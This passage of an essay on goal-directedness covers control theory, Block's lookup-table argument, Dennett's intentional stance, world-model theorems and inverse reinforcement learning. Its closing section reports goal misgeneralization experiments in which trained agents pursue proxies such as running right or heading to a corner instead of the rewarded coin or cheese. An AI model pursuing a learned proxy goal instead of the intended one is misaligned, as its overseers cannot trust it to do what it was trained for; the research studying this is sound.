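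To cover functions as well, Woodfield brought in the idea of good. An agent acts because it believes that the act will lead to something good, and a heart beats because beating does lead to something good for the animal. Nissen, in *Woodfield's Analysis of Teleology*, replied that this only looks like a single account, because "good" means desired in the agent's case and beneficial in the heart's. Besides, someone who drinks poison believing it is medicine acts for a merely apparent good, but hearts don't beat for the sake of apparent benefits. Nissen also denied that people desire all their goals.

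These objections weaken the attempt to unify goals and functions more than the idea that having a goal requires representing it. A harder problem for that idea is explaining what makes a state of the cat's brain represent a *mouse*. If it does so because it normally guides the cat to mice, then Woodfield's theory, like Perry's, needs an external relation as well as an inner state.

### Testing for a controlled variable

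The American control theorist William Powers had a more concrete idea of what the inner state is, and a way to look for it. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) blamed a diagram of Wiener's for misleading a generation of psychologists. In the diagram, an arrow labelled "input" enters a device that subtracts the feedback from it. This input is a *reference signal*, the value with which the device compares the feedback, but psychologists naturally took it to be a stimulus. Somebody sets a thermostat's reference signal by turning the dial, whereas Powers argued that an animal's comes from processes inside its body and that nobody outside can adjust it directly. He wrote that another name for such a signal "is purpose".

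It follows that a control system controls what it senses and not what it does. In one of Powers's experiments, a person moves a stick to control a bar of light on a screen, while a computer keeps pushing the bar up or down by slowly changing random amounts. A simple linear version of his equations is:

bar position = stick + disturbance

stick = *G* × (reference − bar position)

The gain, *G*, is how strongly the person reacts to an error. Combining the equations shows that the disturbance moves the bar only 1/(1 + *G*) of the distance it would have moved with no resistance. Powers estimated a gain of at least about 30 for typical subjects. At a gain of 30, a disturbance that would have pushed the bar 31 millimetres moves it only 1 millimetre, and the stick cancels the other 30.

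This suggests a test that uses only outside disturbances:

1. Guess which variable the system is controlling.
2. Work out how far a disturbance would move that variable if nothing opposed it.
3. Apply the disturbance and measure how far the variable actually moves.
4. If it moves much less than expected, find out what is cancelling the disturbance, and check that the system can sense the variable.
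5. Take the value at which the variable stays when there is no disturbance as the estimate of the reference.

If the variable moves as far as expected, the guess was wrong. The courier's engineers could use the test to compare two guesses only if they disturbed the robot's distance from the charger separately from its distance from the corner.

Powers's example of a bird watching a bug shows why it matters to choose the right variable. The bird's eyes are fixed in its head. When the bug moves 10 degrees to the right, the bird turns its head 10 degrees to the right, and the image stays in the same place on its retina. The image hardly moves, so its movement is a poor explanation for the turn. The match between the bug's movement and the head's also reveals little about the bird's nervous system, because the geometry requires any animal with fixed eyes to turn its head by that amount to keep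 the bug in the centre of its view. Powers called this a behavioural illusion. Holt's method is open to the same illusion, since a constant function between an animal's movements and an object may mainly describe the physics that connects them.

Powers applied the same reasoning to rats working for food. Suppose a rat keeps its food supply at 3 pellets a minute and has to press a lever 10 times for each pellet. It will press 30 times a minute. If each pellet requires 20 presses, it will press 60 times. If the experimenter goes back to 10 presses and adds one free pellet a minute, the rate will fall to 20, and with three free pellets the rat will stop. One measurement of the rat's preferred rate of food is enough to predict how often it will press in each case. Powers thought these predictions agreed with what experimenters had seen, though he noted that on extreme schedules the effort would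 disturb the result.

The test also handles the marble better than persistence does. If someone flicks the marble, it rolls back, but only once the push is over. If someone tilts the bowl and keeps it tilted, the marble settles in a new place. Powers's subjects bring the bar almost all the way back while the disturbance continues. The difference is one of degree, however, because the marble moves less in a steeper bowl.

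The test directly measures a value that the system defends. Powers derived his equations without assuming anything about the system's insides, so they cannot prove that an inner signal sets this value. Better evidence for such a signal comes from a person who decides to hold the bar a little above the centre. The screen and the disturbances stay the same, but the person now defends a different position. Something about the person must have changed, and a relation to the surroundings alone can't easily explain that change.

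### Direction from an external field

Some recent philosophers of biology again place the source of direction outside the goal-directed thing. Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, argue that such a thing is always guided by a larger structure around it, which they call a field. A young sunflower turns from east to west during the day. It needs its genes and growth mechanisms to turn, but the sunlight determines the direction, and in a greenhouse with a fixed lamp the plant stops turning from east to west. On their account, a ship's sound field likewise guides a torpedo, and the earth's magnetic field guides sea turtles. Babcock and McShea treat persistence and plasticity as hallmarks of goal-directed systems rather than as a definition, and use fields to explain how such systems achieve them.

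Babcock and McShea's main argument is that a guide needs information about where the goal is. They imagine self-driving cars with no maps or satellite navigation, in which engineers have programmed every turn of the wheel in advance for every possible trip. Such a system would be extremely fragile. The route-replaying courier works the same way, so a single obstacle can stop it. Babcock and McShea use the car example to argue that genes do not guide an embryo's development. In their view, larger chemical and electrical patterns across the embryo guide its cells, while the genes supply the machinery.

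Intentions are a harder case, because when someone wants bread, the direction seems to come from inside. Babcock and McShea reply that the desire is external to the person's *thoughts*. On their view, it surrounds those thoughts like an electric field around a charged particle, and brings them back to bread after a phone call or some grumbling about the car keys. They admit that neuroscientists know little about how desires and thoughts are physically related. Even if they are right, the desire is still inside the person. A state that persists through distractions and keeps steering someone towards bread is very nearly a governing propensity, so an internalist can readily accept it.

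In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) distinguish being goal-directed from being *self*-directed. They hold that a system has more agency the more fields it contains and the more deeply these are nested. On this view, a torpedo and a hungry animal may both be goal-directed, but the animal is much more self-directed.

Garcia-Valdecasas (2025), in *Living systems are targeted*, objects that field theory still counts too many physical processes as goal-directed. He distinguishes "terminal" processes, which run towards greater entropy, from "targeted" ones, which stay away from equilibrium by exploiting that tendency. A cup of coffee cools until it matches the room, whereas a mouse burns food to stay warmer than the room. He argues that living things produce their own sources of guidance and direct their activity partly towards themselves. This gives a reason to treat organisms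 differently from marbles, but it would also exclude the torpedo, and not everyone will want that.

Field theory also has difficulty with systems that respond to the same field in opposite ways. Babcock and McShea discuss an organism that moves towards light at one stage of its life and away from it at another, because a gene has switched. They say this involves two goal-directed systems, with the light guiding the organism's movement and probably some larger field in its body guiding the switch. But the light only indicates where the lamp is. Whether the organism approaches or retreats depends on the state of the switch. Likewise, the air around a thermostat determines the current reading of 12 degrees, but the dial determines the target of 20. Babcock and McShea could answer that the person who set the dial is part of a larger field, as natural selection is for the organism. That would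 explain how the dial came to be at 20, but if it slipped to 10 by accident, the furnace would turn off just as it would if someone had set it to 10.

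## Same behaviour, different mechanism

The courier robot with a camera and the one with a table of 600 entries behave identically on an open floor, so any difference in their goals would have to come from their mechanisms.

### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used a machine like the second robot to argue against behaviourist theories of intelligence. He defended "psychologism", the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it.

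Block imagined a team of programmers who list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies all make sense. They might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It does the same after each further sentence from the judge, using only conversations that begin with everything typed so far. The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster".

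His argument can be restated for goals:

1. Suppose that having a goal is just having the capacity to act as a goal-seeker would, whatever situation arises.
2. A system's senses can distinguish only finitely many inputs, so in a limited time it can receive only finitely many sequences of them.
3. In principle, programmers could therefore list every sequence and write next to it the move that a goal-seeker would make.
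4. A machine that only looked up its moves in this list would have the same capacity as the goal-seeker.
5. Such a machine has no goal.
6. So having a goal is not just having that capacity.

Block thought that Martians who behaved like us would be intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours. He claimed only that some kinds of processing are too simple to count as intelligent.

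The fifth premise is the most open to dispute. It is less obvious for goals than for intelligence, because people who would never call a torpedo intelligent may still say that it is after a ship. An internalist can support the premise by pointing out that no part of the table represents reaching the charger or stays active from one move to the next.

### How fast the table grows

The courier's table needs only 600 entries because the courier's best move depends only on where it and the charger are now. Suppose instead that the charger can appear in any of the other 24 cells after each move, and that a good courier would learn to predict its position from where it appeared before. The table then needs an entry for every possible history. The courier's own position follows from where it started and the moves it has looked up, so each step multiplies the number of histories by 24.

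| Step | Entries needed for that step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 600 |
| 2 | 14,400 |
| 3 | 345,600 |
| 10 | about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| 57 | about 10⁸⁰ |

The last figure is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

A list covering conversation would be even longer. Block assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. If an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings. The programmers could save space by writing only one reply to each remark, so that the list branches only when the judge speaks, but on the same assumptions that still leaves 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations.

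### Replies to the argument

Block answered the objection that nobody could build such a table by saying that it only has to be logically possible, because behaviourists were offering an account of what intelligence *is*. This is a fair answer to the constitutive question, but on the evidential question the size of the table helps the externalist. A robot that copes with a long and varied task can't be using a complete table, so its success is evidence that it has a more compact internal mechanism. The courier's engineers can't rely on this argument, because 600 entries fit easily on a chip.

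The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who responded to an early version of Block's argument at a conference in 1978, suggested that the behaviourist definition should also require an intelligent system to give sensible replies without letting its search grow exponentially. Block replied that this concedes his point, because the added condition is about what happens inside the system.

Another reply is that the purpose lies in the table's history. The programmers chose each move because it would bring the robot closer to the charger, so the table stores their purpose. Block agreed that his machine's apparent intelligence belonged to its programmers. He compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. But he added that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had arisen by cosmic accident, because its processing would be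 just as simple.

Anyone who thinks a table's goal comes from its history must therefore say that if one of two identical tables was written and the other arose by accident, only the written one has a goal. An externalist who counts the past among a system's external relations can accept this, but an externalist who relies on dispositions cannot. This reply also has trouble with trained systems, because if a training program filled in the 600 entries by trial and error, nobody chose any of the moves for the sake of the charger.

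A third reply is that "goal" just means a kind of behaviour. Hanoch Ben-Yami argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. An externalist might similarly look for a difference in what the two robots do. For example, the robot with the table eventually runs out of entries, while the robot with the camera could carry on. Block had considered this kind of objection and replied that people can't carry on for ever either. To say that they *could* if they had unlimited memory and never got bored, we have to distinguish the parts of their minds.

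An externalist can also accept that the robot with the table has a goal. This is consistent, but it leaves out a difference that matters to anyone who wants to alter the robots. If the engineers change one entry in the table, that robot changes one move in one situation. If they replace the other robot's stored picture of the charger with a picture of a bucket, it will drive to buckets from anywhere on the floor. The robots respond to outside events in the same way until someone alters their internals, much as Packard and McGaugh's rats made the same turn until a drug revealed what controlled it.

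### The intentional stance

Dennett had a more general reason to accept that the robot with the table has a goal. He distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we use its physical state and the laws of nature. From the *design stance*, we assume it will do what it was designed to do. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Nobody could work out a chess program's next move by following the electric currents in the computer, but anyone who knows chess can predict that it will take an undefended queen. Dennett held that a system has beliefs and goals if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and well. According to *Dennett's Ark* in the London Review of Books, people take this stance all the time because no other would work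 as well.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, answered the worry that this view makes goals a convenient fiction by comparing them to centres of gravity. Nobody will find a centre of gravity by cutting an object open, but it is a good abstract object because it is useful for prediction. By contrast, Dennett's "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost, is just as well defined but useless. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing them one by one.

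The courier's table contains such a pattern. Each entry is one of four moves, which takes 2 bits to record, so the whole table takes 1,200 bits. One short rule produces all of it: drive east or west to the charger's column, then north or south to the charger. The rule is still useful if the table contains a few mistakes, because each mistake takes only about 12 bits to record, 10 for which entry is wrong and 2 for the actual move. Six mistakes add 72 bits to the rule, while about 100 would cancel the saving. The pattern is there whether or not anyone notices it, although people can choose whether to use it. The pattern is also the same in both robots, so Dennett can reject Block's fifth premise as applied to goals.

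The usual objection is that the intentional stance attributes too many goals. On this view, a thermostat "wants" the room to be at 20°C, "believes" it is at 12°C and "therefore" turns on the furnace. Dennett accepted this consequence. He could exclude the marble in the bowl because simple physics already predicts its path, so attributing to it a desire to reach the bottom adds nothing. But simple physics predicts the thermostat's behaviour almost as easily.

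The philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests a remedy in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. Under his "unity condition", we can attribute beliefs and goals only when they unite episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. The rats that swam and then waded through Macfarlane's maze meet this condition because their different movements led to the same food. A thermostat fails it because one simple mechanism explains everything it does.

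Bennett's condition excludes the thermostat but, taken strictly, would have the odd result of giving a goal to the robot with the table and denying one to the robot that looks for its charger with a camera. This is because a single mechanism explains all the camera robot's moves, whereas only the goal connects the 600 entries in the other robot's table. To avoid this result, we would have to say how simple a mechanism must be before it makes talk of goals unnecessary. Researchers have since turned the intentional stance into numerical measures of goal-directedness, which face the same problem.

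### A task that was meant to reveal planning

Psychologists face a smaller version of the problem raised by Block's imaginary machine. A *model-based* chooser uses an internal model of the task to predict where each option leads, while a *model-free* chooser repeats whatever was rewarded before. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a two-step task to distinguish the two without devaluing any outcome.

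On each of about 200 trials, 17 volunteers first chose between two Tibetan characters, here called A and B. A led to state *a* 70 per cent of the time and to state *b* otherwise. For B, these odds were reversed. In either state, the volunteers then made a second choice, which could win them money. The chances of winning drifted slowly, so they had to keep learning.

Suppose someone chooses A, unexpectedly lands in *b*, and wins. A model-free chooser will be more likely to choose A again, because A paid off. A planner will be more likely to switch to B, because *b* now looks better and B usually leads there. Planning can therefore be recognised when a win makes people more likely to repeat their first choice after a common transition but less likely after a rare one.

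The volunteers showed signs of both strategies. Overall, wins made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices and found a median weight on planning of 39 per cent.

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed that a program can produce this mark without planning. They simulated several programs on a simplified version of the task, in which the common transitions happened 80 per cent of the time. One of the two states paid off on 80 per cent of visits and the other on 20 per cent, and from time to time they swapped. One program learned these responses by trial and error:

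| How the last trial ended | Next first choice |
|---|---|
| Win in *a* | A |
| No win in *a* | B |
| Win in *b* | B |
| No win in *b* | A |

If this program chooses A, lands in *b* and wins, it will choose B next, as a planner would. But it chooses from a lookup table with four entries, without computing where A or B leads. The standard analysis would still classify it as a planner.

Researchers can distinguish this program from a planner by checking the influence of earlier trials, because its choice depends only on the last trial, whereas a planner's also reflects earlier ones. A second program is harder to distinguish. It estimates from the pattern of wins which state is currently better, and has a fixed response to each estimate. Its choices reflect earlier trials in much the same way as a planner's, and it wins about as often. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart only by fitting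 rival models to whole sequences of choices.

Their result doesn't overturn the human findings. In the original version of the task, the program with four responses produced only a weak version of the mark, and Akam and colleagues thought there was strong evidence that people plan when someone has explained the task to them. They were more worried about animals, which practise for so long that they could learn such rules. Researchers also can't identify planners in the original task by how much they win, because in the simulations the planner won on 55.7 per cent of trials and the simplest model-free program on 55.8 per cent. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) also reports simulations in which planning gave no advantage on this task.

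Changing the task can distinguish planners from subjects that imitate planning with fixed responses. In a version described in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021), the experimenters occasionally swapped the transitions, so that A usually led to *b* and B to *a*. After a swap, a win in *a* is a reason to choose B. A subject with the old fixed responses will still choose A, but a planner can adjust once it has noticed the change.

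The devaluation test has a similar limit. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) discusses agents that store how often each state follows another separately from how much each state is worth. If a food loses its value, such an agent can change its choices without simulating the steps that lead to the food. Passing the test is still evidence against a simple habit, because the agent connects its acts with their outcomes, but it isn't evidence of step-by-step planning.

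### From competent behaviour to an internal model

Other researchers have tried to prove that competent behaviour limits what the mechanism can be. In 1970, the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They measured a regulator's success by how low it kept the entropy of the outcomes, which falls as the outcomes vary less. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) notes that Conant and Ashby assumed that the regulator knows the system's exact state and that nothing happens by chance.

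The proof starts with a regulator that faces the same state on several occasions and switches between two actions. If the actions have different results, the regulator could make the outcomes vary less by sticking to one of them. If they have the same result, switching is an unnecessary complication. The simplest of the best regulators will therefore always respond to the same state with the same action. Perry's thermostat, for example, adds more heat the colder the house would otherwise be, so its responses mirror the weather. Conant and Ashby called this kind of mirroring a model.

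The theorem establishes less than its title suggests. It applies only to regulators that are not needlessly complex. It also allows a regulator to do the same thing in every state, so in a perfectly insulated house, a heater that is always off would count as a "model" of the weather. And it doesn't identify a goal, because a temperature that stays at 5°C is as steady as one that stays at 20°C.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem that applies to every good regulator, including those that can't see everything around them. It still assumes that time passes in steps and that nothing happens by chance. An observer chooses a "good set" of states for the agent and its environment. The agent is a good regulator if there is some starting point from which it and its environment stay in the good set for ever.

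For example, suppose a heater warms a room by 1 degree per step when it is on, and the room cools at the same rate when it is off. After each step the heater reads the temperature, then switches on at 20°C or below and off at 21°C or above. The observer wants the room to stay between 19°C and 25°C. If the heater starts either on with the room at 19 or 20, or off with the room at 21 or 22, it will be in one of these two conditions after every later step. The observer can therefore treat "on" as a belief that the room is at 19 or 20, and "off" as a belief that it is at 21 or 22. Each reading updates the belief correctly, and both beliefs fall within the range the observer wants.

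Virgo and colleagues proved that this always works by showing that a set of states that the agent and its environment never leave is equivalent to a set of beliefs that always update consistently. The attributed beliefs may be trivial, however. A doorstop that does its job has only one state, so the observer must attribute to it a single, unchanging belief. A detective's state, by contrast, changes with each new clue. They relate their work to Dennett's. The patterns that make an interpretation possible are real, but the observer supplies the goal, and another observer might choose a different one.

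Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result about models that are accurate enough to simulate the environment. By a *world model* they mean an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. They made these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any of them to any other. The probabilities never change, and the agent always sees which state it is in.
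- The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions from the goal and what has happened so far, without randomness.
- For every goal with up to *n* successive sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

Under these conditions, someone who can only give the agent goals and watch its choices can estimate every transition probability *P*, with an error of at most

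√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

If *P* is 0.7, *n* is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07.

The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose one cell of the courier's floor is slippery, so that driving east from it works only 70 per cent of the time. The engineers tell the robot to make ten attempts, and let it aim for either "at most *r* successes" or "more than *r*". It has to commit with its first move, going north for the first option and south for the second. When *r* is 6, the chance of at most six successes is 35 per cent, so a perfect robot goes south. When *r* is 7, the chance of at most seven is 62 per cent, so it goes north. From the switch at seven out of ten, the engineers can infer that the probability is about 0.7. An imperfect robot might switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

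The result does not extend to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can choose perfectly without its choices revealing the probabilities. In their experiments, the method worked better than the theorem guarantees. They trained agents in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the third assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average.

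*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and to agents that can't fully see their surroundings. In the second case, the best policy for the goals in the proof can be to choose the right bet and then wander at random. Cifuentes points out that such an agent may achieve its goal without knowing it.

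### Why a recoverable model is not yet a goal

Richens and colleagues say they proved only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their theorem holds regardless of the agent's internal design, including for a lookup table with an entry for every goal and every history. The engineers could offer the table the same bets and recover the same probabilities, so the theorem can't distinguish Block's machine from a planner. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for many different things, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one.

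Even an agent that plans with its model must get its goal from somewhere else, because the model is the same whatever the goal is. The slippery cell lets the robot through 70 per cent of the time whether the robot is looking for the charger or trying to avoid it. Richens and colleagues describe planning as working out a policy from a goal and a model, and their own method as working out the model from the policy and the goal, so the goal is an input in both cases. Their agent also receives the goal again with every decision. The theorem doesn't require anything inside the agent that would keep it pursuing the goal if the engineers stopped supplying it.

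## How many goals fit the same behaviour

Richens and colleagues gave an agent its goals and recovered its model of the environment from its choices. In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer instead knows the environment and tries to work out the goal, by looking for a reward function that would make the agent's policy the best one. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for the policy that earns the most. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention drivers who would find it hard to describe their own incentives, and psychologists who want to know what motivates a mouse.

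Any reward function that fits an agent's behaviour is enough to copy the agent. But Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that predicting what the agent will do in a changed environment may require the correct one.

### One policy, many rewards

Even if the engineers know what the courier robot would do from every cell of its original floor, many reward functions fit that behaviour. For example, if every cell earned the same reward, all policies would be equally good, including the courier's, and no experiment can rule this out. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policies are best, and neither does adding 5 to each, at least in the endless runs the theory assumes. Amin and Singh regard such differences as superficial, like the difference between counting in dollars and in cents.

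Other differences between goals matter. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a cell *x*. The agent may value only *x*, or it may also value a second cell, *y*, a little, and so go through *y* whenever this doesn't lengthen the trip. Adding walls to the maze can settle the question. For instance, the agent might then turn out to prefer *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4.

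A technique called shaping produces stranger alternatives. Give each cell *s* any number Φ(s), and change the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* as follows:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

γ is the discount rate, the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. At a rate of 0.9, 10 points one step from now are worth 9 points today. Suppose the charger is worth 1 point, and Φ is 10 in a cell that contains a bucket and 0 everywhere else. Driving into the bucket's cell earns 0.9 × 10 = 9 points, nine times as much as the charger. Driving out one step later loses 10 points, which after discounting cancels the 9 exactly. Staying loses 1 point a step for ever, which after discounting also adds up to 9. The best policy is therefore still to drive to the charger, even though the list of rewards would make anyone reading it think that the robot was after buckets.

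Rearranging the floor would not reveal this reward in behaviour. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment, as long as the discount rate stays the same.

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much freedom is left in a single environment. They assumed an agent that chooses better moves more often but tries every move sometimes, with a known amount of randomness λ. For any policy π of this kind, and any function *v* that gives each state a number, the following reward produces exactly that policy:

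f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

E[v(s′)] is the average of *v* over the states that action *a* may lead to. The last two terms have the same form as shaping, with −v in place of Φ. On the courier's floor, with the charger fixed, a reward function consists of 100 numbers, one for each of 4 moves in each of 25 cells. The probabilities of the four moves in each cell must add up to 1, so the policy provides only 75 independent numbers, which leaves 25 in the reward function that could be anything.

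### The planner and the anti-planner

These results assume that the agent chooses well or makes only random mistakes, but people's mistakes are often systematic. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) therefore treated both an agent's reward function and its planner, which turns the reward function into a policy, as unknown. They proved that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner.

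Suppose the charger is just north of the courier. On one account, driving north is worth 1, every other move is worth 0, and a planner picks the move with the highest value. On another, driving north is worth −1, every other move is worth 0, and an anti-planner picks the move with the lowest value. Both accounts predict that the courier drives north. They also make the same predictions for longer trips on any floor, so changing the layout cannot distinguish a competent robot that seeks the charger from one that wants to avoid it but always picks the worst move for doing so.

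Two other accounts fit the robot's behaviour just as well. The planner may ignore rewards and always produce the same policy, in which case the reward can be zero everywhere. Or the planner may look only one move ahead, with a reward of 1 for whichever move the robot makes.

When several hypotheses fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and its reward. Changing a planner and reward into their opposites takes only two minus signs, so both descriptions are about equally long. The other two accounts are close to the minimum possible length, because a short program can construct each of them from the policy. A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it would have to specify details such as how much an irrelevant number influences what someone will pay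 for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. Preferring the simplest account therefore doesn't distinguish a reward from its opposite, and may favour an absurd account over a sensible one.

The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true account is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured that realistic accounts are longer, and they gave examples but no proof.

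Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward from its behaviour by assuming the agent is rational enough that its choices tend to increase that reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption "normative" and argue that it can't be derived from observation alone.

This does little to weaken the external position in the courier's case. On that position, a robot that reaches the charger from every starting point, round every obstacle, has the charger as its goal by definition. Looking inside the robot wouldn't settle the sign anyway, because if a stored number makes it approach the charger, an engineer can describe that number as a high value the robot maximises or a low one it minimises.

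Outcome devaluation also doesn't show whether a rat is maximising or minimising its reward. The rats pressed the lever less once they had come to dislike the food, which counts against a planner that ignores rewards. But an anti-planner, which minimises reward, would also press less, because on that account the food has gone from bad to good.

The result is more troubling when applied to people who often fail to do what they want. If a man swears off cigarettes but keeps smoking, his smoking may show what he wants most, or it may be a failure to do what he wants. His other behaviour, such as paying for a clinic, helps, but drawing a conclusion from it still requires deciding which of his acts to count as mistakes.

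### What varied environments can recover

If the observer does know the planner, behaviour can reveal a great deal. Two results show how much, under different conditions:

| | Amin and Singh | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Always chooses a best action | Chooses better actions more often, with known randomness |
| Reward depends on | The state | The state and the action |
| Observer sees | The whole policy in each environment | The whole policy in two environments |
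| Environments | Any the observer cares to design, with the same states | Known, with the same states and actions, and "value-distinguishing" |
| What the observer learns | The reward to within ε, up to scale and an added constant, unless it is the same everywhere | The reward up to an added constant, if any reward fits both policies |

Amin and Singh's method needs a number of environments that grows only as log(d/ε), where *d* is the number of states and ε is the allowed error. It starts with a knockout tournament. In each round, the observer builds an environment where the agent chooses between staying in one state and moving to another, for many pairs of states at once, and keeps the preferred states. For the courier's 25 cells, five rounds find the best cell and five more find the worst. The observer then offers a choice between staying in an ordinary cell and taking a gamble that leads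 permanently to either the worst cell or the best. Adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent shows where the ordinary cell's value lies between the other two. Each round halves the uncertainty for every cell at once, so seven rounds measure all of them to within 0.01, bringing the total to 17 environments.

An experimenter cannot make a real floor teleport a robot between cells, and Amin and Singh considered such freedom unrealistic. They also simulated an experimenter who can only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze, where one cell is worth 10 points, five are worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of many methods typically misjudged the value of at least one cell by more than 5 points. A series of mazes, each chosen to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, was an effective way to identify the rewards.

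Cao and colleagues need only two environments, but these must differ in the right way. Let γ and *T* be the discount rate and transition probabilities in one environment, and γ̃ and *T̃* those in the other. The pair is value-distinguishing if the equation

w(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′)

can hold for every state and action only when at least one of the functions *w* and *w̃* is constant. Each side is a shaping term, so the condition excludes any reward that shaping could disguise in both environments at once. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the failure directly: nobody can identify the reward if one potential in the first environment and another in the second lead to the same shaped reward. Repainting the courier's floor would fail in this way, because the two sides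 of the equation would be identical whenever *w* and *w̃* were.

A different discount rate can be enough to make the two robots behave differently. At a rate of 0.5, the shaped reward for the bucket no longer cancels out. Driving in still earns 9 points, but the 10-point penalty for leaving now counts as only 5. A robot with that reward would turn aside for a bucket next to its route, while a robot whose only goal was the charger would not.

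On the courier's open floor this works for every shaping term. The equation has to hold for all four moves from a cell, so γw − γ̃w̃ must have the same value in every cell the robot can reach from it in one move. These groups of cells overlap, and pushing against a wall links a cell to its neighbours, so the value is the same across the whole floor. The equation also makes w − w̃ equal to that value. If γ and γ̃ differ, both can be true only if w is constant.

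A deadline can also let an observer separate immediate rewards from later ones, even on one floor. Cao and colleagues proved this for agents whose reward doesn't change over time, when the observer knows their policy at every step and any reward they receive at the end. The observer can separate the rewards because the last choice before the deadline depends only on the immediate and final rewards, while earlier choices also depend on later steps. If nothing happens by chance and the agent can stay in its starting cell for a step, the run needs to be only one step longer than the trip to the farthest cell. The courier can stay put by pushing against a wall, and its farthest cell is eight moves away, so nine steps would be enough.

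These results favour the external side, since they recover a reward from behaviour without examining the agent's internals. But they assume the reward stays the same when the environment changes. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same assumption about experts with different discount rates or environments. An observer can only partly check this assumption. If no reward fits both policies, at least one assumption was wrong, but the observer can't tell which from this alone. Internalists and externalists can disagree about whether such a reward is a persisting propensity or only a stable pattern of dispositions, but whether a trained system has anything so stable is an empirical question.

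### Goal misgeneralization

Engineers know the reward function they use to train an agent, but not what the agent will pursue in other environments. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues something other than the goal it was trained to pursue. They distinguished this from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies.

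Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game with enemies and obstacles to avoid. They trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end. Randomly placing the coin in just 2 per cent of the training levels made this much less common. Even agents trained without these levels missed the coin less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so it had some influence on them.

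Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to test whether the agent was heading for it or simply moving right. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and a coin on the screen made no discernible difference to those values. The same training had therefore replaced the coin with rightward movement in the agent's behaviour and with the wall in the critic's estimates.

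The permeable wall doesn't show that moving right was a goal. A habit of pressing "right" while dodging obstacles would produce the same result, much as habit kept Packard and McGaugh's rats turning left.

The maze experiments are stronger evidence of a goal. A simulated mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, it went to the corner. Since the walls differed from maze to maze, no fixed series of turns could have taken it there. Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's position within larger and larger regions around the corner. The agents improved, but they continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

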